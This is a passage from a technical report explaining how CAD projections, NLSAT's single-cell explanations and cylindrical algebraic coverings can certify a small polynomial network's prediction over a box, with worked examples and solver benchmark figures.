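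A program can sometimes skip the thin cells, such as curves and isolated points. The program of Lee and colleagues computes an open CAD, which keeps only the cells of full dimension. In the running example that leaves 43 of the 137 cells, all with rational sample points, so the program never calculates with irrational numbers. An open CAD can decide whether g is at least zero on the box, because if g were negative anywhere in the closed box, it would also be negative at nearby interior points. Szász and colleagues use this weaker property, which accepts ties. Deciding whether g is strictly positive still requires checking the boundary.

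### The projections of Collins, McCallum and Lazard

In three dimensions, a base cell may be a plane curve along which a discriminant is zero. The polynomial above the curve then has a repeated root at every point of it, but a double root could still become a triple root at some point. The discriminant is zero in both cases, so checking its sign does not detect the change.

Collins's original projection solves this by keeping more polynomials. Besides discriminants and resultants, it includes further determinants, called subresultant coefficients, which show how many roots coincide. It also repeats the calculation with the leading terms of each polynomial removed, in case the leading coefficients vanish. It works for every input, but the extra polynomials lead to many more in later projections.

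McCallum's projection keeps only the coefficients, discriminants and resultants, but it requires each projection polynomial to be order-invariant on the base cells, not just sign-invariant. This means that the polynomial vanishes to the same order throughout a cell. At x = 0, for example, x vanishes to order 1 and x² to order 2, so the order gives information about repeated roots that the sign does not. Brown later showed that the leading coefficients are usually enough in place of all the coefficients. Lazard's projection keeps the leading coefficient and the trailing one, which is the term without the variable being removed.

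Applied literally to the running example, the projections give these decompositions:

| Projection | Coefficients kept | Critical values | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | all | 15 | 247 |
| McCallum | all | 11 | 191 |
| Lazard | leading and trailing | 10 | 173 |
| Brown | leading | 8 | 137 |

Because the leading coefficient of g is constant, the usual shortcuts bring all four down to 137. The reductions are much greater with more variables. *Lazard-style CAD and Equational Constraints* (Davenport, Nair and colleagues, 2023) cites an example in six variables. After four projections, Brown's version has 18 polynomials and McCallum's has 129. After five, Brown's has 141, while McCallum's was too large to compute and probably has more than 8,000.

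### Nullification

McCallum's projection has a weakness: it can fail when a polynomial becomes identically zero above a base point, which is called nullification. England (2013), in *An implementation of CAD in Maple utilising McCallum projection*, explains that the smaller projection always works for up to three variables, and gives an example with four. In this report's notation, the polynomial is

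p = x₄² + x₂x₃ − x₁².

A network with one layer of four squaring units can have this margin, because x₂x₃ = ((x₂ + x₃)² − (x₂ − x₃)²)/4.

Removing x₄ leaves the discriminant, a constant multiple of q = x₂x₃ − x₁². At x₁ = x₂ = 0, q is zero for every x₃, so it has no separate roots at which to divide the line above that point. But its order of vanishing changes along the line, from 1 where x₃ is not zero to 2 at x₃ = 0. A program that ignored q would treat the whole line as one cell. That cell would not be order-invariant, so McCallum's theorem would no longer guarantee that p is delineable over it. *Summer Research Report* (2018) describes the general danger that necessary information can be lost when a polynomial vanishes, causing the program to miss real roots.

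If nullification happens only above isolated points, as in this example, the program can add a polynomial that marks the change of order. Here that polynomial is x₃, and England's program then completes a decomposition with 73 cells. If nullification happens above a whole curve or surface, McCallum's method may have to stop. According to Davenport and colleagues, it then reports an error rather than returning a wrong result. The user can switch to Collins's projection or a later variant of it. *Recent Advances in Real Geometric Reasoning* also mentions adding the polynomial's partial derivatives and resuming the projection, but its authors knew of no program that did this.

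Lazard's method avoids the problem by changing how lifting substitutes a sample point. As *Validity proof of Lazard's method for CAD construction* (McCallum, Parusiński and Paunescu, 2016) describes it, the program substitutes one coordinate at a time, and before each substitution it divides out any factor that would make the polynomial zero. For q at the point (0, 0), setting x₁ = 0 gives x₂x₃. Setting x₂ = 0 would now give zero, so the program first divides by x₂, which leaves x₃. The root x₃ = 0 is exactly where the order changes.

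Lazard proposed the method in 1994, but other researchers found a gap in the proof. *On Lazard's Valuation and CAD Construction* (2015) reports that the projection had been shown to be valid for well-oriented inputs, meaning those without the harmful kind of nullification. That result did not cover the inputs for which the method was most useful. McCallum and colleagues then proved the method correct for all inputs.

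Some newer programs still use McCallum's projection. *Extensions of the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering Method for Quantifiers* (2024) uses it for efficiency and simplicity, and its algorithm returns "unknown" when it detects nullification. Such a program is sound but not complete, even with unlimited time. It is unclear how often nullification would affect trained networks. *Recent Advances in Real Geometric Reasoning* says random polynomials should be well-oriented with probability 1, but describes a family of practical problems that often are not. Trained weights may resemble random numbers, but networks with many zero or repeated weights have more structure and could be more prone to nullification.

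### Lifting only where the region requires it

The full decomposition of the running example has 137 cells, but certification uses only nine. Partial CAD avoids building many of the others by checking the constraints during lifting. Two of the box constraints, x₁ ≥ 1/2 and x₁ ≤ 3/2, involve only x₁, so the program can test them on the base cells. Of the 17 base cells, 14 violate one of these constraints, and the program never builds the 110 cells above them. Of the remaining 27 cells, 18 violate a constraint on x₂, so the program evaluates g on only nine. If one of these evaluations found a counterexample, the program could stop immediately.

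Partial CAD saves more work as the number of variables grows, because discarding a base cell avoids building all the cells above it in later lifting steps. It still requires the same projection phase as a full decomposition.

*Abstract Partial Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* goes further by letting fast, incomplete proof methods rule out cells during lifting. Its motivating example asks whether a sum of 100 squares can be negative. A full CAD in 100 variables would be infeasible, but a simple sign check shows that the sum cannot be negative. For a network, interval arithmetic could rule out cells in the same way. If it gives a positive lower bound for the margin above a base cell, the program does not need to lift there.

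*On Minimal and Minimum Cylindrical Algebraic Decompositions* (Michel, Mathonet and Zénaïdi, 2024) proves that any set in the plane described by polynomial conditions has a unique coarsest CAD, though in three or more dimensions there may be several that cannot be simplified further. In the running example, the set of counterexamples in the box is empty, so its coarsest CAD is a single cell, the whole plane. But using this decomposition would require already knowing that the set is empty, which is what the computation is meant to determine. A practical alternative is to start from a sample point and build only the cell around it, as NLSAT does.

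### The largest box that can be certified

Let the box extend ε on either side of (1, 0) in each coordinate, with ε between 0 and 1. The box with ε = 0.5 passes, and the same polynomials give the exact value of ε at which certification first fails.

Within this box, the derivative of g with respect to x₁ is 16x₁ + 2x₂ + 6, which is at least 22 − 18ε and therefore positive. The lowest value of g must lie on the left side, where x₁ = 1 − ε. Along that side, g is a downward-opening parabola in x₂, because of the term −3x₂², so its minimum is at one of the two corners. The value at the upper corner exceeds the value at the lower corner by 4ε(2 − ε), which is positive. The minimum is therefore at the lower left corner:

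g(1 − ε, −ε) = 7ε² − 26ε + 14.

This is positive until ε reaches its smaller root,

ε = (13 − √71)/7, or about 0.653.

Every closed box with a smaller ε is certified. At exactly this value, the lower left corner is a tie, which goes to class 1. With ε = 0.66, the corner (0.34, −0.66) has a margin of about −0.11, so it is a counterexample.

CAD can find the same number without reasoning about slopes and corners, by treating ε as a third variable and eliminating it last. The resultant of g and x₂ + ε is g(x₁, −ε), and the resultant of that polynomial and x₁ − 1 + ε is 7ε² − 26ε + 14. The program can store the largest radius exactly, as this polynomial and the interval from 0.65 to 0.66.

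## Building one cell around one sample: how NLSAT searches

Most cells of a full decomposition are irrelevant to the property being checked. Nalbach, Ábrahám and colleagues (2024) point out in *Levelwise construction of a single cylindrical algebraic cell* that a CAD can be used to decide every formula built from the same polynomials, although a solver has to decide only one. Partial CAD avoids building many of the unneeded cells, but it still computes the complete projection first.

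NLSAT tries a point first and computes projection polynomials only if the point fails, using only the constraints that caused the failure. It then rules out a whole cell around the point in which the same failure occurs everywhere. Jovanović and de Moura introduced this algorithm in *Solving Non-linear Arithmetic* (2012) and described the size of the projection as a key obstacle to using CAD on larger problems. With a limit of 900 seconds per problem, their prototype solved 1,534 of 1,658 test problems, compared with 1,491 for Mathematica and 1,390 for the CAD program QEPCAD. The prototype did much worse on a group of geometry problems of increasing dimension, solving 13 of 45.

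### The search loop

NLSAT takes a list of clauses as input. A clause is one or more constraints joined by "or", and at least one of them must hold. Each side of a box is a clause with a single constraint. For a digit classifier, "g₂ ≤ 0 or g₃ ≤ 0 or … or g₁₀ ≤ 0" is one clause with nine constraints.

NLSAT handles the variables in a fixed order. For each variable it considers the clauses in which that variable is the last to appear, and it repeats these steps:

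1. **Choose constraints.** The earlier variables already have values, so each constraint has one unknown left. Root isolation gives the exact intervals of values that satisfy it, known as its feasible set. If only one alternative in a clause can still hold, NLSAT accepts it. If several can, it picks one.
2. **Assign a value.** Once every clause for this variable has an accepted constraint, NLSAT picks a value that satisfies all of them and moves to the next variable.
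3. **Detect a failure.** If every alternative in some clause would leave no value for the variable, the current choices cannot lead to a solution.
4. **Explain the failure.** NLSAT computes a new clause, the explanation, which rules out a cell around the values chosen so far.
5. **Backtrack.** It undoes choices until the explanation can hold again, adds the explanation to the list of clauses, and continues.

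If every variable receives a value, the loop ends with the answer "satisfiable", and the values of the input variables are a counterexample. If the clauses still contradict each other after backtracking has undone every choice, the loop ends with "unsatisfiable", and the prediction holds on all of R.

Wang (2024), in *clauseSMT*, distinguishes two causes of failure. The first is choosing a bad value for a variable. For the constraint y² + x + 1 ≤ 0, choosing x = 2 leaves no value for y, but x = −2 does. The second is choosing the wrong alternative within a clause. Suppose one clause requires y to be between −4 and −2 or between 2 and 4, and another requires it to be between −6 and −5 or between 1 and 5. If NLSAT picks the first alternative of the first clause, neither alternative of the second fits, although y = 3 satisfies both clauses. A query with a single margin polynomial over a box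 contains no "or", so only values can be chosen badly. Combined queries for several classes and networks with ReLU units involve both kinds of choice.

When the property holds, no counterexample exists, so NLSAT will run into failures whatever choices it makes. Its running time then depends on how many explanations it needs and how long each takes to compute.

Backtracking can skip several variables at once. In the slides for their conference talk, *Solving Nonlinear Arithmetic* (2012), Jovanović and de Moura give an example in which the search has chosen x = 0, y = 2 and z = 1 and then reaches the constraint xw = 1. When x = 0, no value of w satisfies this constraint, whatever y and z are. The explanation rules out x = 0, so NLSAT returns directly to x. A search that undid only its latest choice would first try other values of z, of which there are infinitely many.

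### What an explanation contains

To build an explanation, NLSAT first reduces the failure to a conflicting core, a minimal set of constraints that leaves no value for the current variable. Jovanović and de Moura use an example with three constraints:

x² + y² < 1,
−4xy − 4x + y > 1,
x³ + 2x² + 3y² < 5.

Suppose the search has chosen x = 0.5. The first constraint then requires y to lie between about −0.87 and 0.87, and the second requires y < −3. No y satisfies both, so the core leaves out the third constraint, and NLSAT never projects its polynomial.

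Next, NLSAT finds how far x can move before the reason for the failure might disappear. The discriminant of the first polynomial is zero at x = −1 and x = 1. The leading coefficient of the second, 1 − 4x, is zero at x = 1/4. The resultant of the two is zero at x = 0 and at about x = −0.84. The nearest of these values on either side of 0.5 are 1/4 and 1. Between them the roots of the two polynomials keep their order, so the two constraints remain incompatible. The explanation is therefore:

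x ≤ 1/4, or x ≥ 1, or one of the two core constraints is false.

The size of the cell depends on the chosen value. Choosing x = 0 also fails, because the second constraint then requires y > 1. But 0 is a root of the resultant, so its cell is a single point and the explanation rules out only x = 0.

With more variables, the bounds on one variable can depend on the earlier ones. For example, the constraint x² + y² + z² < 1 describes an open ball. If the search has chosen x = 3/4 and y = −3/4, the constraint becomes z² < −1/8, which no z satisfies. The discriminant with respect to z is zero on the circle x² + y² = 1, and the discriminant of that circle with respect to y is zero at x = −1 and x = 1. These zeros bound the excluded cell, which consists of all points (x, y) with x between −1 and 1 and y below the lower half of the circle.

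In the explanation, the solver writes the lower half of the circle as "the first root of x² + y² − 1 in y". This is an indexed root expression, which identifies one root of a polynomial by its position. To evaluate it, the solver substitutes the values of the earlier variables and isolates the roots. Because explanations can use these expressions, they can contain constraints that were not in the query.

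Working from cores can also let NLSAT omit resultants between the margins of different classes. For a digit classifier with all nine margins in one query, a full projection includes 36 of these resultants, one for each pair of margins. Suppose NLSAT has fixed every input except the last, and all nine margins are positive for every value of the last input that R allows. Each alternative then conflicts with the region's constraints alone, so each explanation needs only one margin and NLSAT can leave out all 36 resultants.

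### Constructing a cell one variable at a time

The original NLSAT uses Collins's projection but leaves out coefficients that are irrelevant near the sample, and later methods leave out more. *Constructing a single cell in cylindrical algebraic decomposition* (Brown and Košta, 2015) starts with the whole space as the cell and shrinks it by processing the polynomials one at a time, so the result depends on their order. The levelwise method of Nalbach and colleagues instead processes all polynomials with the same main variable together, so it can compare their roots before deciding what to project.

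The input is a set of polynomials in x₁, …, xₙ and a sample point s. Starting with i = n, the method does the following:

1. Take the polynomials in which xᵢ is the last variable, and substitute the sample's values for x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁. If one of them becomes identically zero (nullification), stop and report failure.
2. Isolate the real roots of the resulting one-variable polynomials and sort them.
3. If sᵢ is one of these roots, require xᵢ to equal that root. Otherwise, take the nearest root on each side of sᵢ as a bound. If there is no root on one side, the cell is unbounded in that direction.
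4. Store each bound as an indexed root expression, because its value changes with the earlier variables.
5. Add the discriminants, coefficients and resultants that keep these bounds valid. They contain only x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁.
6. Reduce i by one and repeat, until x₁ has its bounds.

*Projective Delineability for Single Cell Construction* (Nalbach, Michel and colleagues, 2025) lists the theorems behind step 5. As in a full CAD, discriminants and leading coefficients keep each polynomial delineable, and resultants keep the root curves of different polynomials in the same order. Delineability ensures that "the second root" always refers to the same curve. One coefficient that is nonzero at the sample keeps a polynomial from becoming identically zero elsewhere in the cell.

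These theorems rely on McCallum's projection, so nullification makes the method fail. The solver can then fall back on the original NLSAT construction, which is slower but always works. In tests on a standard library of 11,552 problems, Nalbach and colleagues found that nullification stopped about 18% of the cell constructions, or about 6% when simpler techniques dealt with the easier failures first. Most of these problems come from other fields, so the rate could be different for trained networks.

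An explanation starts with an extra step because the variable that caused the failure has no sample value, and so there is no particular interval to preserve. The solver must instead preserve the order of all the roots in that variable, which Nalbach and colleagues do with a resultant for each pair of neighbouring roots. The levelwise method then starts from the preceding variable.

### Which resultants can be skipped

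A full projection computes a resultant for every pair of polynomials because any two root curves might cross, but for a single cell, only crossings with its bounds matter.

An example from Nalbach and colleagues has the unit circle, two parallel lines and the sample (1/8, −3/4). The lines are x₂ = (x₁ − 1)/2 and x₂ = (x₁ + 1)/2. At x₁ = 1/8, the roots in x₂ are, from lowest to highest:

| Root at x₁ = 1/8 | Curve |
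|---|---|
| −0.99 | lower half of the circle |
| −0.44 | lower line |
| 0.56 | upper line |
| 0.99 | upper half of the circle |

The sample has x₂ = −0.75, so the lower half of the circle and the lower line bound it. The circle's discriminant is zero at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, and the resultant of the circle and the lower line is zero at −0.6 and 1. The cell therefore extends from x₁ = −0.6 to x₁ = 1.

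The upper line crosses the circle at x₁ = 0.6, but on the circle's upper half, well above the cell. The upper line is also parallel to the lower line, so it cannot reach the cell. The method therefore skips the resultant of the upper line and the circle. Including it would end the cell at 0.6.

The solver can also chain comparisons. If one root stays above a second, and the second stays above the cell's upper bound, the solver doesn't need to compute a resultant to compare the first root with the bound. With ten polynomials in the same variable, a full projection computes 45 resultants, while comparing each polynomial only with the two that define the bounds takes at most 17.

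Nalbach and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the resultants: comparing each root directly with the nearest bound, comparing neighbouring roots, and going through polynomials of low degree, whose resultants are easier to compute. Within 15 minutes per problem, the three versions solved 9,308, 9,311 and 9,304 problems, while the original NLSAT projection solved 9,057. Skipping resultants clearly helped, but the choice between the three versions made little difference to the totals. The three versions solved partly different sets of problems, and 9,403 problems were solved by at least one of them.

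Nalbach and colleagues looked at 3,226 problems that all three versions of the solver solved using cell construction and without the fallback. Each problem took only about 4.4 cells on average, and the cells involved about 8.5 variables. A full decomposition in eight variables has 3⁸ = 6,561 cells even if each variable has only a single root. The average covers only problems that the solver finished in time, so it leaves out the hardest ones.

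The savings are larger when the sample lies on a root. Only the polynomial that defines the root must then be delineable, and each other polynomial needs only a resultant with that one. This is common in the layered encoding, where an equation fixes the value of each hidden unit.

Factoring also helps keep the cell large. If the circle and the two lines were multiplied into one polynomial, its discriminant would contain all their resultants, including the unnecessary one, and the cell would end at 0.6. Factoring the product first restores the larger cell. In a full CAD, factoring saves time but leaves the cells unchanged. The benefit is easily lost, because adding 1 to a product of two polynomials can make it impossible to factor while barely changing the picture. A margin polynomial with trained weights will probably not factor, though the polynomials that projection produces from it may.

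### NLSAT on the two-input network

The query for the running example contains the four sides of the box and the negated property:

g = −3x₂² + (2x₁ + 2)x₂ + 8x₁² + 6x₁ ≤ 0.

NLSAT starts with x₁, which the box limits to values from 0.5 to 1.5, and might pick x₁ = 1. The negated property then becomes −3x₂² + 4x₂ + 14 ≤ 0, which holds only if x₂ is at most about −1.59 or at least about 2.93. The box limits x₂ to values from −0.5 to 0.5, so no value of x₂ works with x₁ = 1.

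The core consists of g ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ −1/2 and x₂ ≤ 1/2. All three are necessary, since dropping the lower bound on x₂ would allow a solution below the box and dropping the upper bound would allow one above it. The roots at x₁ = 1 are −1.59, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.93. To preserve this order, the solver computes the discriminant of g and the resultants of g with x₂ + 1/2 and x₂ − 1/2.

The largest root of these three polynomials is 0.25, from the resultant with the bottom side. It is the nearest root below x₁ = 1, and there is none above. The explanation is:

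x₁ ≤ 1/4, or x₂ < −1/2, or x₂ > 1/2, or g > 0.

The query rules out the last three alternatives, which leaves x₁ ≤ 1/4. The box requires x₁ ≥ 1/2, so no value of x₁ remains. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means the network predicts class 2 on the whole box.

Any other starting value between 0.5 and 1.5 would have given the same explanation, because none of the three polynomials has a root in that range. The explanation also shows that g is positive wherever x₁ > 1/4 and x₂ is between −1/2 and 1/2, so the result would still hold if the box extended to the right without limit.

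Partial CAD lifted over three base cells and evaluated g on nine cells, while NLSAT isolated roots above only one value of x₁. Both computed the same discriminant and resultants of g, so in this small example NLSAT saved work only in lifting.

### The cell around the test input

The levelwise method can also start from the full test input, (1, 0), with g as its only polynomial. The two roots of g then bound x₂, and at x₁ = 1 they are −1.59 and 2.93. The only polynomial to add is the discriminant of g, whose larger root is (−2 + √3)/5, or about −0.054. The cell contains every point with x₁ above this value and x₂ between the two roots of g. Since g(1, 0) = 14, g is positive throughout the cell.

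This cell is larger than the strip from the explanation and shows how far the prediction of class 2 extends around the test input. The cell alone does not show that the box lies inside it, because its construction ignored the sides of the box. Showing that requires the resultants with the top and bottom sides, which raise the lower limit on x₁ from −0.054 to 0.25, where the lower root of g reaches the bottom side, x₂ = −1/2.

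The same cell appears when NLSAT solves the layered encoding, in which y₁ = u² and y₂ = v² are the outputs of the hidden units and the negated property is y₂ − y₁ − 1 ≤ 0. With the order x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂, the search can choose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which forces y₁ = 1. It then needs four explanations:

| Constraints that conflict | What the explanation rules out |
|---|---|
| y₂ = v² and y₂ ≤ y₁ + 1 (16 against at most 2) | y₁ < v² − 1 |
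| y₁ = u² and y₁ ≥ v² − 1 (1 against at least 15) | the cell of g around (1, 0) |
| x₂ at or below the first root of g, and x₂ ≥ −1/2 | x₁ > 1/4 |
| x₂ at or above the second root of g, and x₂ ≤ 1/2 | x₁ > (−7 + √41)/16, about −0.037 |

The first explanation forces NLSAT to reconsider y₁, and the second x₂. The last two rule out the remaining values of x₂ at x₁ = 1. Together, the explanations again require x₁ ≤ 1/4, which contradicts the box.

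### A run that finds a counterexample

With ε = 0.7, the box extends from 0.3 to 1.7 in x₁ and from −0.7 to 0.7 in x₂, and the property is false. As before, NLSAT can start with x₁ = 1, which leaves no value for x₂. The resultant of g with the new bottom side is 8x₁² + 4.6x₁ − 2.87, and its larger root is about 0.377. The explanation excludes every x₁ above this root.

After one failed attempt, the solver has narrowed x₁ to the values from 0.3 to about 0.377, a range that contains all the counterexamples in the box. If it picks x₁ = 0.35, then g ≤ 0 restricts x₂ to values between −0.7 and about −0.659. Choosing x₂ = −0.7 gives the counterexample (0.35, −0.7), where the scores are 6.0275 for class 1 and 5.7475 for class 2, so the margin is −0.28 and the network predicts class 1.

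### Why the search ends

Jovanović and de Moura prove that NLSAT terminates if the constraints in all explanations come from one finite set, which they call a finite basis. If each explanation excluded only the failed point, the search might never stop, even with backtracking, because there are infinitely many real values to try.

Projection provides such a set. Applying the full projection repeatedly to the polynomials in the query, until only polynomials in x₁ are left, produces a finite list. The cell around any sample the search reaches has bounds defined by polynomials from this list, because constructing a single cell uses only part of the full projection. Later failures may involve bounds from earlier explanations, but the polynomials defining those bounds are already on the list, as are their projections. Each polynomial has at most as many roots in a variable as its degree, so there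 are only finitely many possible bounds and only finitely many explanations that can be built from them.

Each explanation is false under the choices that led to the failure, so NLSAT has to change at least one of them. It cannot return to the excluded cell while the same core constraints hold. Since there are only finitely many possible explanations, the search eventually finds a solution or runs out of choices. This gives no practical time limit, because the full projection can be doubly exponentially large.

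Promies, Nalbach and colleagues (2025) show in *More is Less* how termination can fail without a finite basis. They speed up cell construction by replacing a complicated bound with a simple linear one slightly closer to the sample. The next sample can then fall in the gap between the two bounds and fail for the same reason. A new linear bound closes part of the gap, but another sample can fall in the rest, and this can continue forever. Limiting the number of replacements restores termination, because after the last one every explanation comes from the finite basis.

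### Why "unsatisfiable" is a proof

NLSAT finds explanations by trying particular values, but the explanations hold for all real numbers. In the running example, trying x₁ = 1 led the solver to the explanation that no point with x₁ > 1/4 satisfies all three core constraints.

When NLSAT answers "unsatisfiable", the query and the explanations contradict each other by logic alone. Jovanović and de Moura describe the skeleton of the proof as a resolution proof. Each resolution step takes a clause containing a constraint and another containing its negation, and combines them into a new clause without that constraint. If these steps produce a clause with no alternatives left, the query has no solution. The resolution steps are easy to check, but the explanations are harder to check because they depend on the theory of CAD.

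The excluded cells together cover every combination of values that the region allows, and in each cell some of the query's constraints are incompatible. Unlike the cells of a CAD, they may overlap and need not form a decomposition. Nalbach and Ábrahám (2025), in *A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination*, note that NLSAT has no explicit cell structure but implicitly computes something similar to the coverings that other solvers construct directly. For the two-input network, the single excluded interval x₁ > 1/4 covers the box's entire range of x₁, from 0.5 to 1.5.

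## Choosing among solvers and speeding them up

Several programs can answer a certification query exactly. The computer algebra systems Maple and Mathematica and the free tools QEPCAD B and Redlog compute CADs. Among SMT solvers, Z3 and Yices 2 use NLSAT, cvc5 builds coverings, and SMT-RAT, a research solver from RWTH Aachen University, implements both. All these methods are doubly exponential in the worst case, but their speed on a given problem can differ greatly.

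### Cylindrical algebraic coverings

A covering is a set of possibly overlapping cells that together fill the space, each of which excludes a solution. Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints*, build one variable at a time. Their method takes a list of constraints that must all hold and proceeds as follows:

1. Substitute the values chosen so far into the constraints whose last variable is the current one. Root isolation then gives the intervals on which each constraint fails.
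2. If these intervals leave a gap, choose a value in the gap and move to the next variable. If no variables remain, the chosen values are a solution.
3. If the intervals cover the whole line, discard any that lie inside another, and compute projection polynomials that keep the rest overlapping.
4. Return to the previous variable. The nearest roots of those polynomials on either side of its value enclose an interval that fails for the same reason. Exclude this interval and continue from step 2.
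5. When the excluded intervals for the first variable cover the line, report "unsatisfiable".

For the two-input network with ε = 0.5, the sides of the box exclude x₁ < 1/2 and x₁ > 3/2, so the method can choose x₁ = 1. At x₁ = 1, the other two sides exclude x₂ < −1/2 and x₂ > 1/2, and the constraint g ≤ 0 excludes x₂ between −1.59 and 2.93. These three intervals cover the x₂-line. The method uses the discriminant of g and its resultants with the top and bottom sides to show that the intervals still overlap for all x₁ > 1/4, so it excludes all x₁ > 1/4. The intervals x₁ < 1/2 and x₁ > 1/4 cover the x₁-line, which proves the property.

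This covering has four cells: the half-plane x₁ < 1/2 and three cells above x₁ > 1/4. The full decomposition has 137 cells. The proof does not use the right side of the box, x₁ ≤ 3/2.

NLSAT computes the same three polynomials here, but it stores every explanation as a clause that applies for the rest of the search. The covering method keeps an excluded interval only until an earlier variable changes value. It therefore avoids a growing list of clauses, which Ábrahám and colleagues describe as a scaling problem for NLSAT, but it may have to derive the same conflict again.

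The covering method can also postpone projection. Suppose NLSAT and the covering method have each chosen values for x and y and find that no value of z works. To build its explanation, NLSAT projects all the way down to x. The covering method projects only as far as y and tries another value of y. It projects down to x only if every value of y fails, so it sometimes avoids the repeated projections that cause doubly exponential growth.

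Ábrahám and colleagues show how much work the method avoids, using an example with three constraints in three variables. A full CAD of the polynomials has 3,509 cells and took Maple about 20 seconds. The projected polynomials divide the strip between x = −1 and x = 1 into 17 cells, but the method can exclude the whole strip with four overlapping intervals of y. It finds a solution at the third value of x it tries.

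They also compared the methods inside SMT-RAT, so that all of them shared the same basic algebra routines. With 60 seconds per problem, the solvers handled this many of 11,489 problems:

| Method | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD, full projection first | 4,277 | 3,407 | 7,684 |
| CAD, projecting step by step | 4,309 | 4,207 | 8,516 |
| Coverings | 4,365 | 4,373 | 8,738 |
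| NLSAT | 4,521 | 4,409 | 8,930 |

Full CAD was fastest on trivial problems. NLSAT led overall, but only narrowly on unsatisfiable problems, which correspond to certified properties. NLSAT and coverings also differed widely in which problems they solved. NLSAT solved 555 problems on which coverings timed out, and coverings solved 358 on which NLSAT timed out.

Nullification occurred in 82 of the problems. All the answers were correct, but the theory did not guarantee the "unsatisfiable" ones. Newer versions of SMT-RAT add partial derivatives of the nullified polynomial to the projection, which restores the guarantee for both methods.

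### Quantifiers and unknown radii

The original covering method only looks for a solution. *Extensions of the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering Method for Quantifiers* extends it to statements of the form "for every x there is a y". The method tests values of a "there is" variable until one works, collecting the intervals that fail along the way. For a "for every" variable, it stops at the first value that fails and collects the intervals that work.

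A variable can also be left free. The method then collects both kinds of interval and returns a formula for the values of that variable that work. If the free variable is the radius ε of the region, one run gives the exact radius up to which the network can be certified.

CAD tools for computer algebra can also answer such questions. On a collection of 78 formulas, the covering method solved nine more than QEPCAD B and four fewer than Redlog. QEPCAD B gave shorter formulas than the covering method, which matters if a person has to read the result. The comparison left out Maple and Mathematica because of their licences.

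### Fewer constraints in each conflict

When a query contains "or", a solver such as cvc5 uses a separate search to choose among the alternatives and passes the chosen constraints to the covering method. If those constraints have no common solution, the covering method returns a subset of them that also has none. A smaller subset rules out more combinations of alternatives.

Babatunde, England and Sadeghimanesh (2026), in *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT*, look for the smallest such subset that the covering supports. In their example, the constraints are y > x + 1, y > 1 − x and y < 0. The first and third conflict for x > −1, and the second and third conflict for x < 1. These two intervals cover the line. Both conflicts involve y < 0, but each also requires a different one of the other two constraints, so the subset must contain all three.

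This is a variant of the set-covering problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element. Here, an interval counts as covered only if the subset contains every constraint in one of the interval's conflicts. The researchers collected 2,851 distinct such problems from runs on 12 benchmark files. Two simplification rules solved 95.5% of them, and linear programming solved each of the other 129 in under a millisecond.

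The optimisation therefore takes little computation, but Babatunde and colleagues had not yet built it into a solver, so its effect on total running time is unknown. It could help only with queries that contain "or", such as those that combine several classes.

### Replacing complicated bounds with linear ones

Two polynomials of degree 8 in each of two variables can have a resultant of degree 128. The linear bounds of Promies and colleagues avoid some of these resultants. Each bound has the form x = c, where x is the current variable and c is a constant. The resultant of x − c with any polynomial is that polynomial with c substituted for x, so the degree does not grow. The program chooses a fraction with a short numerator and denominator for c, since long fractions slow the arithmetic.

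The cell of g around the test input (1, 0) illustrates the drawback. The exact cell extends left to x₁ = −0.054 and, at x₁ = 1, from x₂ = −1.59 to 2.93. Suppose the program instead uses the bounds x₂ = −1 and x₂ = 2. Substituting them into g gives 8x₁² + 4x₁ − 5 and 8x₁² + 10x₁ − 8, whose larger roots are about 0.579 and 0.554. The new cell is x₁ > 0.579 with −1 < x₂ < 2. This cell is simpler to describe but doesn't reach the left side of the box at x₁ = 0.5, so the solver would need another cell.

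Smaller cells can also keep NLSAT from terminating. Suppose the box extended up to x₂ = 3. With x₁ = 1 in the layered encoding, every x₂ from −0.5 to 2.93 leads to the same conflict. If each new bound lies halfway between the sample and the true root at 2.93, the sample x₂ = 0 gives a bound near 1.46. Trying 1.5 next moves the bound to 2.21, and trying 2.25 moves it to 2.59. The gap between the bound and the root roughly halves each time, so a search that keeps choosing values in that gap never reaches the counterexamples above 2.93.

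To restore termination, Promies and colleagues either stop adding linear bounds after 50 shrunken cells or raise the minimum degree for replacing a bound as the search proceeds. In the second version, after n shrunken cells, the program replaces a bound only if its polynomial has degree at least n/5 + 3, so a bound of degree 8 no longer qualifies after more than 25 shrunken cells. Because the added polynomials are linear, they cannot raise the degrees indefinitely, so eventually no bound qualifies and the solver uses only exact cells.

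The test covered the 1,684 benchmark problems on which SMT-RAT needed cell construction, with a timeout of one minute each. The version with the rising requirement solved 58 more problems than the baseline, 30 of them satisfiable and 28 unsatisfiable. Versions with a fixed degree threshold and a limit of 50 cells solved about 45 more than the baseline. They solved around 40 fewer when the cell limit was removed, which suggests that endless loops are a practical problem, though other causes are possible.

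More accurate approximations, such as sloped lines and piecewise linear bounds, did worse and beat the baseline only slightly, apparently because their coefficients were long. A version that avoided resultants without simplifying the cell's description solved fewer problems than the baseline. Much of the benefit of approximation therefore seems to come from the simpler description, which NLSAT has to evaluate at many later samples.

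The modification barely helped the coverings method, which solved 9,975 of the full set of 12,154 problems with it and 9,964 without it. Promies and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. They suggest this is because coverings, unlike NLSAT, do not use the written descriptions of cells and have no clauses to make up for smaller cells.

The technique also still requires computing discriminants. In a separate experiment with SMT-RAT, Nalbach and colleagues found that discriminants took 55% of the time spent on algebra and resultants only 5%. Deep polynomial networks produce polynomials of high degree, for which linear bounds are most useful, but the discriminants of these polynomials would still be slow to compute.

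### Roots that pass through infinity

Another speed-up removes leading coefficients from the projection. Ordinarily, a cell ends where a root goes to infinity, but a root that goes to minus infinity and returns from plus infinity does not affect a cell in between.

Nalbach and colleagues handle this by joining the two ends of the number line at infinity to form a circle. A polynomial is projectively delineable over a cell if its roots move continuously on this circle without meeting. This weaker condition does not require the leading coefficient.

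For example, suppose a cell lies between the lower half of the unit circle and the line x₂ = (x₁ − 1)/2, and we add the polynomial x₁x₂ + 0.75. Its root in x₂, −0.75/x₁, lies below the cell for positive x₁ and above it for negative x₁. The ordinary method ends the cell at x₁ = 0, where the leading coefficient vanishes, but the projective method extends it to x₁ = −0.6, where the line meets the circle.

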